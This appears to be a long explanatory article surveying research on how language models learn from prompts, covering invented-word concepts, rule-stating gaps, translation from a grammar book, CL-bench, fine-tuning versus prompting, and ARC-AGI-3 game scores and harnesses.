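*Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models*, a master's thesis (Wang, 2025), is the closest thing to a direct test of difficulty for rules in words. Each prompt introduces the invented word "bnik" through 20 small stories, ten where it applies and ten where it doesn't. In one story, there might be 15 apples, Alice has 10 of them, and she does have bnik of the apples. The model then has to judge a new case. Each prompt is based on a rule about the two numbers, and Wang measures the rule's complexity by the number of operations in its shortest description. "More than 5" takes one operation, "less than half" takes two and "between 5 and 10" takes three.

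Wang tested 18 rules at each of five levels, with 1,000 prompts per rule. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 74% for Qwen2 with 72 billion weights, and from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2 with 9 billion. Two other models showed the same trend. Guessing would give 50%, so the models did better than chance even on the longest rules. People also find concepts harder when their shortest logical formula is longer, as the psychologist Jacob Feldman showed in 2000. Neural networks prefer simple rules in training, so we would expect something similar when they learn from examples in a prompt.

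A model can seem to have learned a rule when it has learned a simpler one that gives nearly the same answers. For example, "more than 5" and "more than 5 but not 7" differ only at 7. Wang therefore removed any rule that gave the same answers as a simpler one in all but one or two of about 100 cases. A rule that differed in three cases could stay, so a model could still score well on some of the longer rules by using a shorter one.

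Length may not be the only reason for the drop. English has common phrases for the shorter rules, such as "more than half", which must have appeared many times in the models' training data. A rule like "less than a fifth or more than two thirds" is both longer and much rarer. Twenty examples also locate a single cut-off more precisely than they locate two, so even an ideal learner would do somewhat worse on the longer rules. In a further experiment, a model with 65 billion weights learned "more than" rules more easily than "less than" rules for a given fraction, although Wang's measure counts the two as equally complex.

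### Whether it is learning at all

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, takes the question literally and starts from a formal definition. Roughly, a learner has learned a task if, with high probability, its error on new cases stays below a set limit, even when those cases come from a different distribution than the examples. This is a demanding standard, because the usual textbook version tests a learner only on cases drawn in the same way as its examples.

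The experiments used nine tasks, such as checking a path through a maze or deciding whether a string has an even number of zeros. Most inputs were strings of arbitrary symbols, so that knowing English would help little. Four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5) each made 1.89 million predictions, with up to 100 examples in the prompt. The table shows the models' average score with the best prompt style for each task, beside the score of the best of three conventional machine-learning methods. Guessing gives about 50%, and the highest possible score is 95% because de Wynter deliberately mislabelled one case in 20.

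| Task | Language models | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 87% |
| Is the vending machine's final balance right? | 81% | 84% |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 95% |
| Is this the result of these additions to and removals from a stack? | 73% | 72% |
| Is one half of the string the other half reversed? | 61% | 72% |

The conventional methods had the advantage of training on 2,000 examples, but the language models had help too, because the best prompts usually described the task or included worked steps as well as examples.

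Scores were generally highest with 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful in a typical prompt. With more examples, the differences between models and between prompt styles shrank. The order of the examples made little difference. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, the models did badly with a few examples but nearly caught up with many. This is quite strong evidence that the models learned something from the examples, since they couldn't have worked out the task from the instructions or the symbols.

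However, accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples. It fell most for chain-of-thought prompts, which were often the best on familiar cases. Scores also varied widely between tasks of similar formal difficulty. The models were nearly perfect at searching for "abcabb" but averaged only 63% at checking a route through a whole maze. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one.

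The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and the study left out reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better but to remain brittle on cases unlike their examples.

### Right answers without the rule

A model that answers most new cases correctly may still not have learned the rule. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, October 2026) compared the answers models gave with the rules they stated. The paper used 48 made-up rules about objects with seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high. Each rule depended on only a few of the attributes and might require all of its conditions to hold, any one of them, or some minimum number. Each prompt had 100 or 200 labelled examples, and the researchers checked that only one rule fitted them, so a wrong rule couldn't be blamed on ambiguous examples.

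The four models, which had 24 to 72 billion weights, answered 67% to 83% of new cases correctly. When the researchers asked the models to state the rule and then applied the stated rule to the same cases, it was right only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. No model ever named exactly the right attributes. On average, they listed about seven, which was nearly all the attributes there were. The stated rules contradicted about a third of the models' correct answers.

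The models' answers suggest that they hadn't learned the whole rule, rather than that they knew it and couldn't put it into words. Suppose a holiday cottage is acceptable if its price, its noise and its distance from the sea are each low or medium, and that low, medium and high are equally common for each. Someone who looks only at the price will accept every good cottage and reject 47% of the bad ones. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad cottages, they will score 74%. Someone who looks at price and noise will score 89%. On rules that required every condition to hold, the models scored between 72% and 83%, so they had clearly learned something from the examples, but a model that knew the whole rule would have scored much higher.

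Liu and colleagues then told the models which attributes mattered and which levels each rule allowed. With this help, the models usually wrote down the right rule, except in some cases where they also needed to know how many conditions had to hold. But when the researchers added one wrong level to each attribute's list, the models did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, and in many of them almost never found the right rule. The examples contained enough evidence to correct the mistake, so the models relied on the list more than on the examples.

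Asking for a chain of thought didn't reliably help, but training did. A Qwen2.5 model with only 7 billion weights never stated the right rule before training and did so 97% of the time afterwards, while its accuracy on new cases rose from 64% to 98%. The training covered only rules with a minimum number of conditions, but the model did about as well on the other two types. So a network of that size can infer such rules from examples, and this one hadn't learned to do so in its ordinary training. The study didn't include any of the leading models of 2026.

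### A map the model doesn't use

In another experiment, models picked up a structure from the prompt but then failed to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, placed unrelated words on a four-by-four or five-by-five grid. They then generated a long random walk, in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid, and gave the model only the resulting list of words.

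As the walk went on, the networks' internal activity came to reflect the grid. Words with unrelated meanings, such as "city" and "spoon", produced increasingly similar activity if they were neighbours on the grid. The researchers saw this in three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2, another open model.

The models could reliably continue the walk when it was part of their own reply. When it was in the user's message, a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer, and the models often named a word that wasn't a neighbour. Their internal map was equally good in both cases.

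In a harder task, the walk was followed by about ten pairs of words that fit a rule, such as moving two squares down, and the model had to apply the rule to another word. The open models got about 40% right on the smaller grid and mostly less elsewhere. For a move of one square, picking any word that had appeared next to the given one would be right about a third of the time. When the researchers wrote out every word's coordinates instead, some of the models got more than 75% right on the smaller grid. This suggests the models could often work out the rule from the pairs but had more trouble using a map they had to build from the walk.

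Lepori and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, the leading reasoning models of 2025, though stronger ones have come out since. Both did much better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their performance fell sharply on the grids. Gemini got almost everything right when the coordinates were written out. When asked what structure lay behind a walk, it usually said a grid of the right size, though it didn't have to say where any word belonged. Nobody outside the companies can inspect these models' internal activity, so it is unclear whether they had a map but didn't use it or never formed a good one.

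Users can often solve this problem by writing the structure down. An employer whose departments have complicated reporting lines would do better to give the model the organisation chart than to rely on it to reconstruct the chart from a year of forwarded emails.

### Checking a prompt

The employer can test whether a model has learned the £75 rule from 20 old claims in the prompt. The model should do clearly better with those claims than both with no examples and with the same claims but shuffled labels.

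More examples may also help. Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight on familiar tasks, but de Wynter's unfamiliar tasks needed 50 to 100, so an employer who gives up after five may be stopping too soon. The choice of examples can matter more than the number. If 20 claims are spread at random between nothing and £300, the nearest claims on either side of £75 will be about £30 apart on average, and any cut-off between them fits the examples equally well. Two well-chosen claims, £75 with one signature and £76 with two, narrow that gap to £1.

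When a prompt has only a few examples, their order may affect the answer, as Xie and colleagues found with small networks. The employer can shuffle the claims several times and see whether the decisions change. If they do, a good score from one ordering may have been luck.

Unusual wording does less harm if it is consistent. Tong and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's error after N examples is at most βe^(−αN) + ε. Here α reflects how clearly each example separates the intended task from its closest rival, β covers fixed handicaps such as a misleading instruction, and ε is the model's departure from the ideal. In the earlier case, where each example favoured the intended task by a factor of four, about five extra examples would offset an instruction that favoured the rival by a factor of 1,000, even if every record repeated that instruction. But if every record had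 its own odd label, and each label favoured the rival by a factor of four, the labels would cancel the evidence from the examples, and adding more would not help. A company that calls the second signature "Atlas" throughout should therefore have less trouble than one whose departments each have their own name for it. The proof relies on an assumption about how the model treats wording it has never seen with the task, so the wording is worth testing too.

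The most useful test case is one where the right rule and the obvious wrong rule give different answers. If every claim above £75 in the prompt was for a hotel and every cheaper one was for a meal, "hotels need two signatures" fits the examples as well as "claims above £75 need two signatures". A model using the hotel rule will also do well on new claims, since most hotels cost more than £75 and most meals cost less. A £60 hotel and a £140 dinner would show which rule the model is using. If it gets them wrong, adding a few such claims to the prompt may correct it. The employer can also ask the model to state its rule, but should check the answer against its decisions, since Liu and colleagues found that the two often don't match.

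The test should also include claims unlike any in the prompt, such as one for £9,000 or one in euros, because de Wynter's models did worst on inputs unlike their examples.

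## Teaching a concept with an explanation in the prompt, and when to train instead

The employer can state in the prompt that claims above £75 need two signatures, instead of relying on old claims to teach the rule. Stating the rule leaves no doubt about the cut-off. Current models rarely have trouble with a single rule like this. Learning is much harder when the explanation runs to hundreds of pages and almost everything in it is new.

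### A language from one book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, but the linguist Eline Visser published a 500-page grammar of it in 2022. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used the book to test whether a model could learn a language from its prompt. They gave models as much of the book as would fit, along with a word list and some translated sentences, and asked for translations of new sentences. A linguist who didn't speak Kalamang did the same task with the same materials.

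The usual score for this test is chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short runs of letters a translation shares with a reference translation. A translation can score high even if its meaning is wrong. If the reference is "the dog bit the man", then "the man bit the dog" scores about 73.

*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the scores for translating from English into Kalamang. The 2023 model got 45.8 and the linguist 57.0. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the whole book in its context window, got 59.1.

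It isn't clear that Gemini matched the linguist. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* quotes Google's report that the model translated "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content". But Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, say the models fell short of the linguist. A gap of two points can't settle this, because the test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, as Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. The linguist may also have learned some Kalamang from the test itself, and later rated both Gemini's translations and their own without being fluent.

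Shaw and colleagues made a harder comparison using Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers but very little digital text. GPT-4.1 and a linguist who knew almost no Kanuri each translated 102 fairly complicated English sentences. Native speakers translated the results back into English, and a judge chose between each back-translation and one made from a native speaker's Kanuri translation. On a scale where 100% means the judge chose both equally often, GPT-4.1 scored 29% and the linguist 27%. For fluency, which native speakers judged directly, the scores were 15% and 12%. The differences between GPT-4.1 and the linguist are well within the margin of error.

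The model therefore learned roughly as much as a trained person did, and neither learned to write good Kanuri. Comparing the model with a trained person is fairer than comparing it with native speakers, because a book may not contain enough to teach anyone a language. GPT-4.1 got those scores with a dictionary and the grammar's example sentences, and it scored slightly lower when it also had the rest of the grammar.

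### Whether the grammar helps

Aycock and colleagues investigated which parts of the Kalamang book were useful. They separated its example sentences and word pairs, which make up less than a fifth of the text, from its grammar explanations, and gave different parts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than the one Google had tested. They scored the results with chrF++, a variant of chrF that also accounts for word order, so these scores aren't comparable with the ones above.

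| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The whole book, word list and 400 more sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| The book's example sentences, word list and 400 more sentences | 40.7 | 46.6 |

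Adding the explanations to the examples raised the score by 3.6 points when the model translated into Kalamang, but did not raise it when the model translated into English. The small gain may have come from vocabulary, since the explanations also contain Kalamang words. Across all the prompts, the score closely followed the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt.

Later results are mostly consistent with this. In tests by Shaw and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored 44.7 on the original Kalamang metric with the grammar alone, 56.7 with the sentences alone and 58.2 with both. They also cite a study of 16 languages in which GPT-4 Turbo usually did better with just a dictionary and example sentences than when it was also given the full grammar book.

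These results are weaker evidence against learning from explanations than they look. Nobody can translate "bathe" into Kalamang without knowing the word for it, however well they understand the grammar, and a score based on shared letters gives little credit for grammar. Visser also wrote the book for linguists rather than learners. Aycock and colleagues found that grammatical information did help with more suitable tasks, such as telling a real Kalamang sentence from one with its words rearranged. Gemini did best on that task when the prompt kept the book's examples but replaced its explanations with a structured list of grammatical features, such as rules of word order. So Gemini could use information about grammar, but needed it in a more convenient form than the book's explanations.

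Petty and colleagues tested more directly how well models use rules, by inventing pairs of languages. Each prompt contained a complete set of rules for turning one language into the other, including the vocabulary. They illustrate such rules by turning the English "I open the box" into the Japanese "watashi wa hako wo akemasu". One rule puts the object before the verb, and others replace the individual words. Every sentence had a correct translation, so the researchers could count exact matches instead of shared letters.

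GPT-5 translated nearly perfectly when there were few rules and the sentences were short. The prompt had no similar sentence pairs, so it couldn't have relied on those. But accuracy fell sharply as the number of rules grew towards the several thousand that a human language would need, and it also fell for sentences longer than about 20 words. Changing the word order made almost no difference. The models' most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word, inventing one or leaving one untranslated, so they apparently had more trouble finding the right entry in a very long list than applying the rules of word order.

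The script also affected GPT-5's performance, although it has nothing to do with the grammar. GPT-5 did best when the invented language was written in the Latin alphabet, worse with Cyrillic, and very badly with Hebrew letters and vowel marks. A person who could read all three scripts would presumably find the rules equally easy in each.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, left out the vocabulary lists as well as the examples. They described, in ordinary English, fictional languages with features that are rare or unknown in real ones, and asked models to follow the descriptions. Some translations exactly matched the answer key, and for each rule, at least one of the five model set-ups clearly followed it. The models, which included GPT-4o, varied widely and often produced something more ordinary than the description called for. But the successes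 show that a model can learn a new rule from a description without seeing it applied.

### Manuals, laws and invented games

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of material than language teaching, which isn't why most people put a long document in a prompt. The test, from Tencent and Fudan University, has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. One context might contain the legal system of a fictional country, with precedents, which the model has to use to decide a case. Others contain the rules of a new game, the manual for an unfamiliar product or the results of an experiment. The average input is about 10,000 tokens, and the longest is 65,000.

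Experts spent an average of 20 hours on each context and its tasks. To keep the answers out of the models' training data, they invented material, altered real facts or used very specialised and recent sources. The prompt contains everything needed for the answer. When the researchers removed the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so it is very unlikely that the scores reflect recall.

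When the test came out in February 2026, GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and ten leading models averaged 17.2%. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement on a list, and the lists average 16.6 requirements, so an answer can meet most of them and still fail.

In one task, the user wants a drone to deliver hazardous material urgently in gusting wind, and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but the workflow it offered instead left out a required request for airspace and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met only two of the four requirements, so it failed the task.

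If a model met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 16 or 17 requirements on a list only about a quarter of the time. Mistakes probably cluster, because a model that misunderstands a manual is likely to fail several requirements at once, so the true rate per requirement is probably lower than 92%. Still, a score of 23.7% doesn't mean the model learned less than a quarter of the material. To judge how low the score is, we would need to know how often experts meet every requirement after reading the same documents once.

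An answer that misses a requirement may be useless, such as a drone route that is mostly legal but breaks one rule. Dou and colleagues found that 55% of GPT-5.1's failures involved ignoring something in the context and 62% involved misusing it. About 35% involved the wrong format, which is more a failure to follow instructions than to learn. These figures overlap because one answer can go wrong in several ways.

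Scores varied widely with the kind of material. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks that involved applying regulations, but most models solved less than 15% of those based on a new mathematical system. The models averaged only 11.8% on tasks that required finding patterns in data or reasoning about a simulated environment, so stating a rule in the prompt seems to work better than leaving the model to discover it. More reasoning before the answer raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

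*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), a later study, traced about 17,500 requirements for a good answer and found 95.5% of them in the task or the context. Only 0.4% could not be derived from either, which makes it less likely that the low scores come from unfair marking. The study also tried 12 ways to help models find, reorganise or check the material, but most of the difficulty remained.

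The launch scores are for models from around the end of 2025. Much stronger models have come out since the launch, so 23.7% is a poor estimate of what the best ones can do now. Follow-up studies have mostly worked on methods rather than on ranking the newest models. The July study still used GPT-5.1's result as its reference point, and *Compile, Don't Memorize* (September 2026) used four open models, including Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.

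### The same facts by both routes

A user who can fine-tune a model has to decide whether to train it on new material or put the material in the prompt. The two methods can give different results even when the material is identical.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), which Lampinen also led, compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on invented facts that couldn't have been in the models' pretraining data. Some questions tested reversals and others tested syllogisms, in which the answer follows from two separate statements. For example, if all glons are femps and all femps are troffs, then all glons are troffs. In-context learning could generalise more flexibly than fine-tuning on these kinds of questions.

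A likely reason is that the prompt gives the model all the facts when it answers. If both statements about femps are in the context window, attention can connect them. A fine-tuned model may have seen them in separate documents and never had to combine them. The same explanation applies to the reversal curse, since a model that has a sentence in its prompt can use it in either direction.

The study also describes a way to get some of this flexibility from training. Before fine-tuning, the developers put the facts in a model's prompt, have it write what follows from them, and add those inferences to the training data. This improved generalisation on several tests. The employer could do the same with the staff handbook, so that the training data include the explicit statement that a £90 dinner needs a second signature.

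Fine-tuning can work better when a model has to learn a pattern from many examples. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on the same strings of symbols from invented formal languages. In one language, each string was made of digits arranged by nested rules. A small unit could be "31" or "123", and larger units combined several small ones in a permitted order. The prompt contained only strings, so the models had to learn the rules from examples alone.

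The researchers tested 18 open models with between 0.5 and 13 billion weights. They checked whether each model gave a higher probability to new correct strings than to strings with one symbol added, removed or changed. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the best model families averaged about 0.78, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights scored below 0.6. Fine-tuning usually led to higher scores than prompting with the same number of examples, although the gap was small for a few models.

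Fine-tuning's advantage disappeared on related languages. When the researchers changed one to five of the rules, fine-tuning and in-context learning performed about equally, and both did well only on the language with a single change. Fine-tuning had made the models better at the language they were taught, but no better at adapting to a different one. In-context learning also depended more on which symbols the language used, and did worst with tokens that the models had barely seen in pretraining.

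Adding examples to a prompt eventually stops helping. To find out when, Ghosh and colleagues compared a model's error in predicting new strings with its error on strings already in the prompt. The second error is a practical lower limit on the first, because the model can look those strings up. Once the two errors meet, more examples can't do much. They tried up to 1,536 examples, or about 77,000 tokens, and most models reached this point before filling their context windows. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 can take in 128,000 tokens, but their predictions got worse towards the end of the experiment. Only the Llama 2 and OPT families, with windows of 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, ran out of space while they might still have been improving.

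This comparison didn't test explanations, so it provides little evidence about them. The models were also small, had no training in following instructions and did not write a chain of thought. A leading model of late 2026 might work out some of the rules and write them down. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a longer list of examples will eventually teach a model as much as fine-tuning would.

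### Training a model to use its prompt

Fine-tuning can also improve how well a model learns from a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to translate 11 little-documented languages from prompts containing dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, grammar passages. One group of models was trained to reproduce the correct translations. The other was trained with reinforcement learning, where the models could reason freely and were rewarded based on the chrF scores of their translations.

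They then tested the models on Kalamang and four other languages from families that were not in the training. A version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights averaged 18 points before the extra training and 27 after reinforcement learning. Training it on correct translations instead lowered the average to 9. On languages that were in the training, correct translations worked better, scoring 60 points against 52 for reinforcement learning, and the model kept much more of its ability when the dictionary and examples were removed.

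So training on the right answers mostly taught the model particular languages, while reinforcement learning taught it to use a dictionary and examples to translate a language it hadn't been trained on. The scores are still too low for these small models to be relied on to translate medical advice. The grammar helped least, even after training designed to make the model use its prompt. When the researchers trained and tested versions without one kind of material, scores for translation into Kalamang fell by 8.4 points without the dictionary, 7.3 without the example sentences and only 1.5 without the grammar.

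### Choosing a route

The employer should usually try the prompt first. Writing one takes a few minutes, and anyone can read exactly what the model was told. If the threshold rises from £75 to £100, someone changes one number in the prompt. A fine-tuned model would need more training, then tests to check that it no longer used the old figure.

A model may not reliably use all of a long handbook, even if it fits in the context window. Dou and colleagues found that every model they examined did worse as the input got longer, and Petty and colleagues saw the same with larger sets of rules. For an expense claim, supplying the two relevant pages is therefore better than supplying the whole handbook, provided something can pick out the right pages. If the rules are complicated, a few worked cases may help more than another page of explanation.

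Training is better when a model needs to retain a concept, because an explanation in a prompt has to be supplied again each session. But leaving knowledge out of training doesn't permanently keep it from a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues found that models could still use knowledge withheld from their training when it was in the prompt.

Whether training or prompting takes less computation depends on how often people will use the material. Fine-tuning takes more at the start, while a long prompt adds computation to every answer. Suppose the handbook has 50,000 tokens and the employer trains on 80,000 documents of 500 tokens each, the number Slocum and colleagues used for one false fact, counting the ordinary web pages they mixed in. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as reading, so this would take about as much as reading the handbook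 2,400 times. An office that processes 200 claims a day would reach that many readings in 12 days. If the handbook had 50 rules and each needed as many documents, the office would need 600 days.

An ordinary expense rule should need far fewer documents than a false claim that contradicts what the model already believes. But the estimate leaves out the cost of writing the documents, and many services charge less for text they have recently processed and stored. Researchers are also working on cheaper ways to reuse long documents. *Cartridges* (2025) turns a long context into a compact form that a model can reload, and *SIEVE* (2026) moves written material into the model's weights. Both used the Kalamang book as a test.

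The prompt is usually better when users will ask about the material in unexpected ways, because the model can combine facts that it never saw combined in training. This doesn't always work. Lepori and colleagues showed that models could infer grids but often couldn't use them. Training is better for a skill that stays the same and that the model will use thousands of times, especially if there are plenty of examples and nobody can write down the rule. The employer can also do both, by training the model to check claims against whatever policy it is given and keeping the current threshold in the prompt.

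## Learning an unfamiliar environment by trial and error

If the employer neither states the £75 rule nor shows the model any old claims, the model could still discover the rule by filing a few claims and seeing which are returned. It would have to choose its own examples rather than learn from ones someone else had put in a prompt. It would also have to work out for itself that signatures matter.

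### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of learning with 135 small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 and has published only 25 of the games, so that developers can't train models on the rest. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player has up to five keys, an undo key and sometimes the ability to click on a square, and nothing changes until the player acts. A model is told that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning.

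The designers left out letters, numbers and pictures of real things, and tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. A player needs to know only basic things, such as the fact that objects persist, fall and bounce. The first level is easy enough that random key presses sometimes win it (about once in 355 tries in one game). Later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced, so a player who passed the first by luck will soon be stuck.

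About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, with one attempt and at most 30 minutes. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games because it kept only those that at least two people finished. But in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the results for the 25 public games add up to 145 finished games in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, and only two of 14 finished another.

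The score depends on how many actions a model needs. For each level it completes,

level score = (h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the median number among the people who completed that level. If people needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, it scores 1%. The most it can score on a level is 115%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Later levels carry more weight, unfinished levels score zero, and the overall score is the average over all the games.

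The models tested in March 2026 failed to finish most levels. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. Squaring lowers a slow learner's score sharply, so a model that learned every game but used twice as many actions as people to finish each level would score only 25%. But slowness can't explain averages below 1%, because the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any completed level scores at least 4%.

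### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 went wrong

The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of their play, along with the reasoning behind each move.

Most often, a model identified what a key did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. But it never inferred that it had to turn the container and then pour to reproduce a target picture.

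The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, the old bat-and-ball video game, and wasted its actions testing that idea. Models mistook other games for Tetris, Frogger and Pong. Models in the altered-rule tests had made a similar mistake when they applied the familiar rule.

Sometimes a model won a level despite being wrong about how the game worked. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, using the false hypothesis that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, and Opus kept clicking targets until the run ended. The first level was consistent with both the false hypothesis and the true rule, just as a set of teaching examples can fit both "red" and "tarvel".

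Opus quickly settled on one theory and kept it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any. In a game based on reflections, it identified the mirror effect but then also considered Tetris, Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi. This diagnosis is less certain than the scores because AI models did the first round of analysis, which people then checked, and because GPT-5.5's reasoning came from separate runs, as it returned none in the scored ones.

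### Astra and its two scores

Scores rose quickly over the summer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's new model on the same 55 unpublished games.

The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The standard harness discards the model's reasoning after each move, except for what the model wrote in its visible notes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features for long tasks. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older part with a condensed version (called compaction).

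Astra's reasoning effort is also adjustable. For each setting, the table shows the model's score and the cost of the whole test, to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
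| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra's weights are the same with both harnesses, so the gap in scores comes from how much of its earlier work it could still use at the next move. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. Preserving hidden reasoning doesn't seem to fully explain the gap, because the score with no reasoning effort still rose from 35% to 97%, when there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve. The fuller record of the game presumably helped too, but the results don't separate the two effects.

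A harness can also supply the answers. Researchers at Duke University designed one while looking at three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no advice about games, and Astra did well with it on nearly all of them. It seems fair to count the 99.9% as Astra's own learning, given a working memory. ARC Prize still reports both scores, because the standard harness is the same for every company's model and because ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage with notes alone.

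Scores from the two harnesses shouldn't be mixed when measuring progress. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. On the standard harness alone, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported in August that Sol could beat Opus 5's 30.2% if the software kept Sol's reasoning between moves. The scores below 1% in the spring may therefore have understated what those models could learn, though nobody knows by how much.

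### What Astra did differently

Astra's notes were short and precise. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for three changes to two mechanisms, which it identified by colour number. In another it recorded the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, and The Decoder reported in July that Opus 5 had written equations for reflections.

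In a separate set-up where Astra could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one to predict the patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. A check like that could have helped Opus 4.7 when it wrongly believed that clicking teleported its character.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after models could finish the games. The median covers only people who completed the level, so Astra's advantage over everyone who tried is probably larger. But the test centre paid people $5 for finishing a game, with no bonus for using fewer actions, so they had little reason to think before pressing a key.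 The result shows that Astra needed very little experience of a game, though it may have needed far more thought than people did.

The 99.9% run was also expensive, at about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus the $5 bonus. If they finished 42% of the unpublished games, the same share as for the public ones, ARC Prize paid about $35 per finished game.

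By November other companies had caught up, but only with their largest models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, scored 2.8%, although it solved 89% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test that supplies worked examples. The list doesn't include the harness used for each score, and different harnesses may account for some of the differences. Still, a model can apparently be good at finding a rule in examples it is given and very bad at finding one by acting.

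### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it general intelligence

In April, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The foundation regards Astra as meaningful progress, but it had said when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games are small, their goals are fixed, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. An office employee has to learn while the rules change, and without the signal the games give when a level is complete.

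Training might also have prepared models for this kind of game. The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, either by accident or on purpose. While solving one of those puzzles, Gemini 3 used the correct number-to-colour code, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Keeping the games private stops a model from memorising their solutions, but a company could still train it on thousands of imitations. A model trained that way would still have to work out the rules of each new game, so its score would be evidence of learning, but weaker evidence that it can learn in other kinds of environment.

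### Practising a board game

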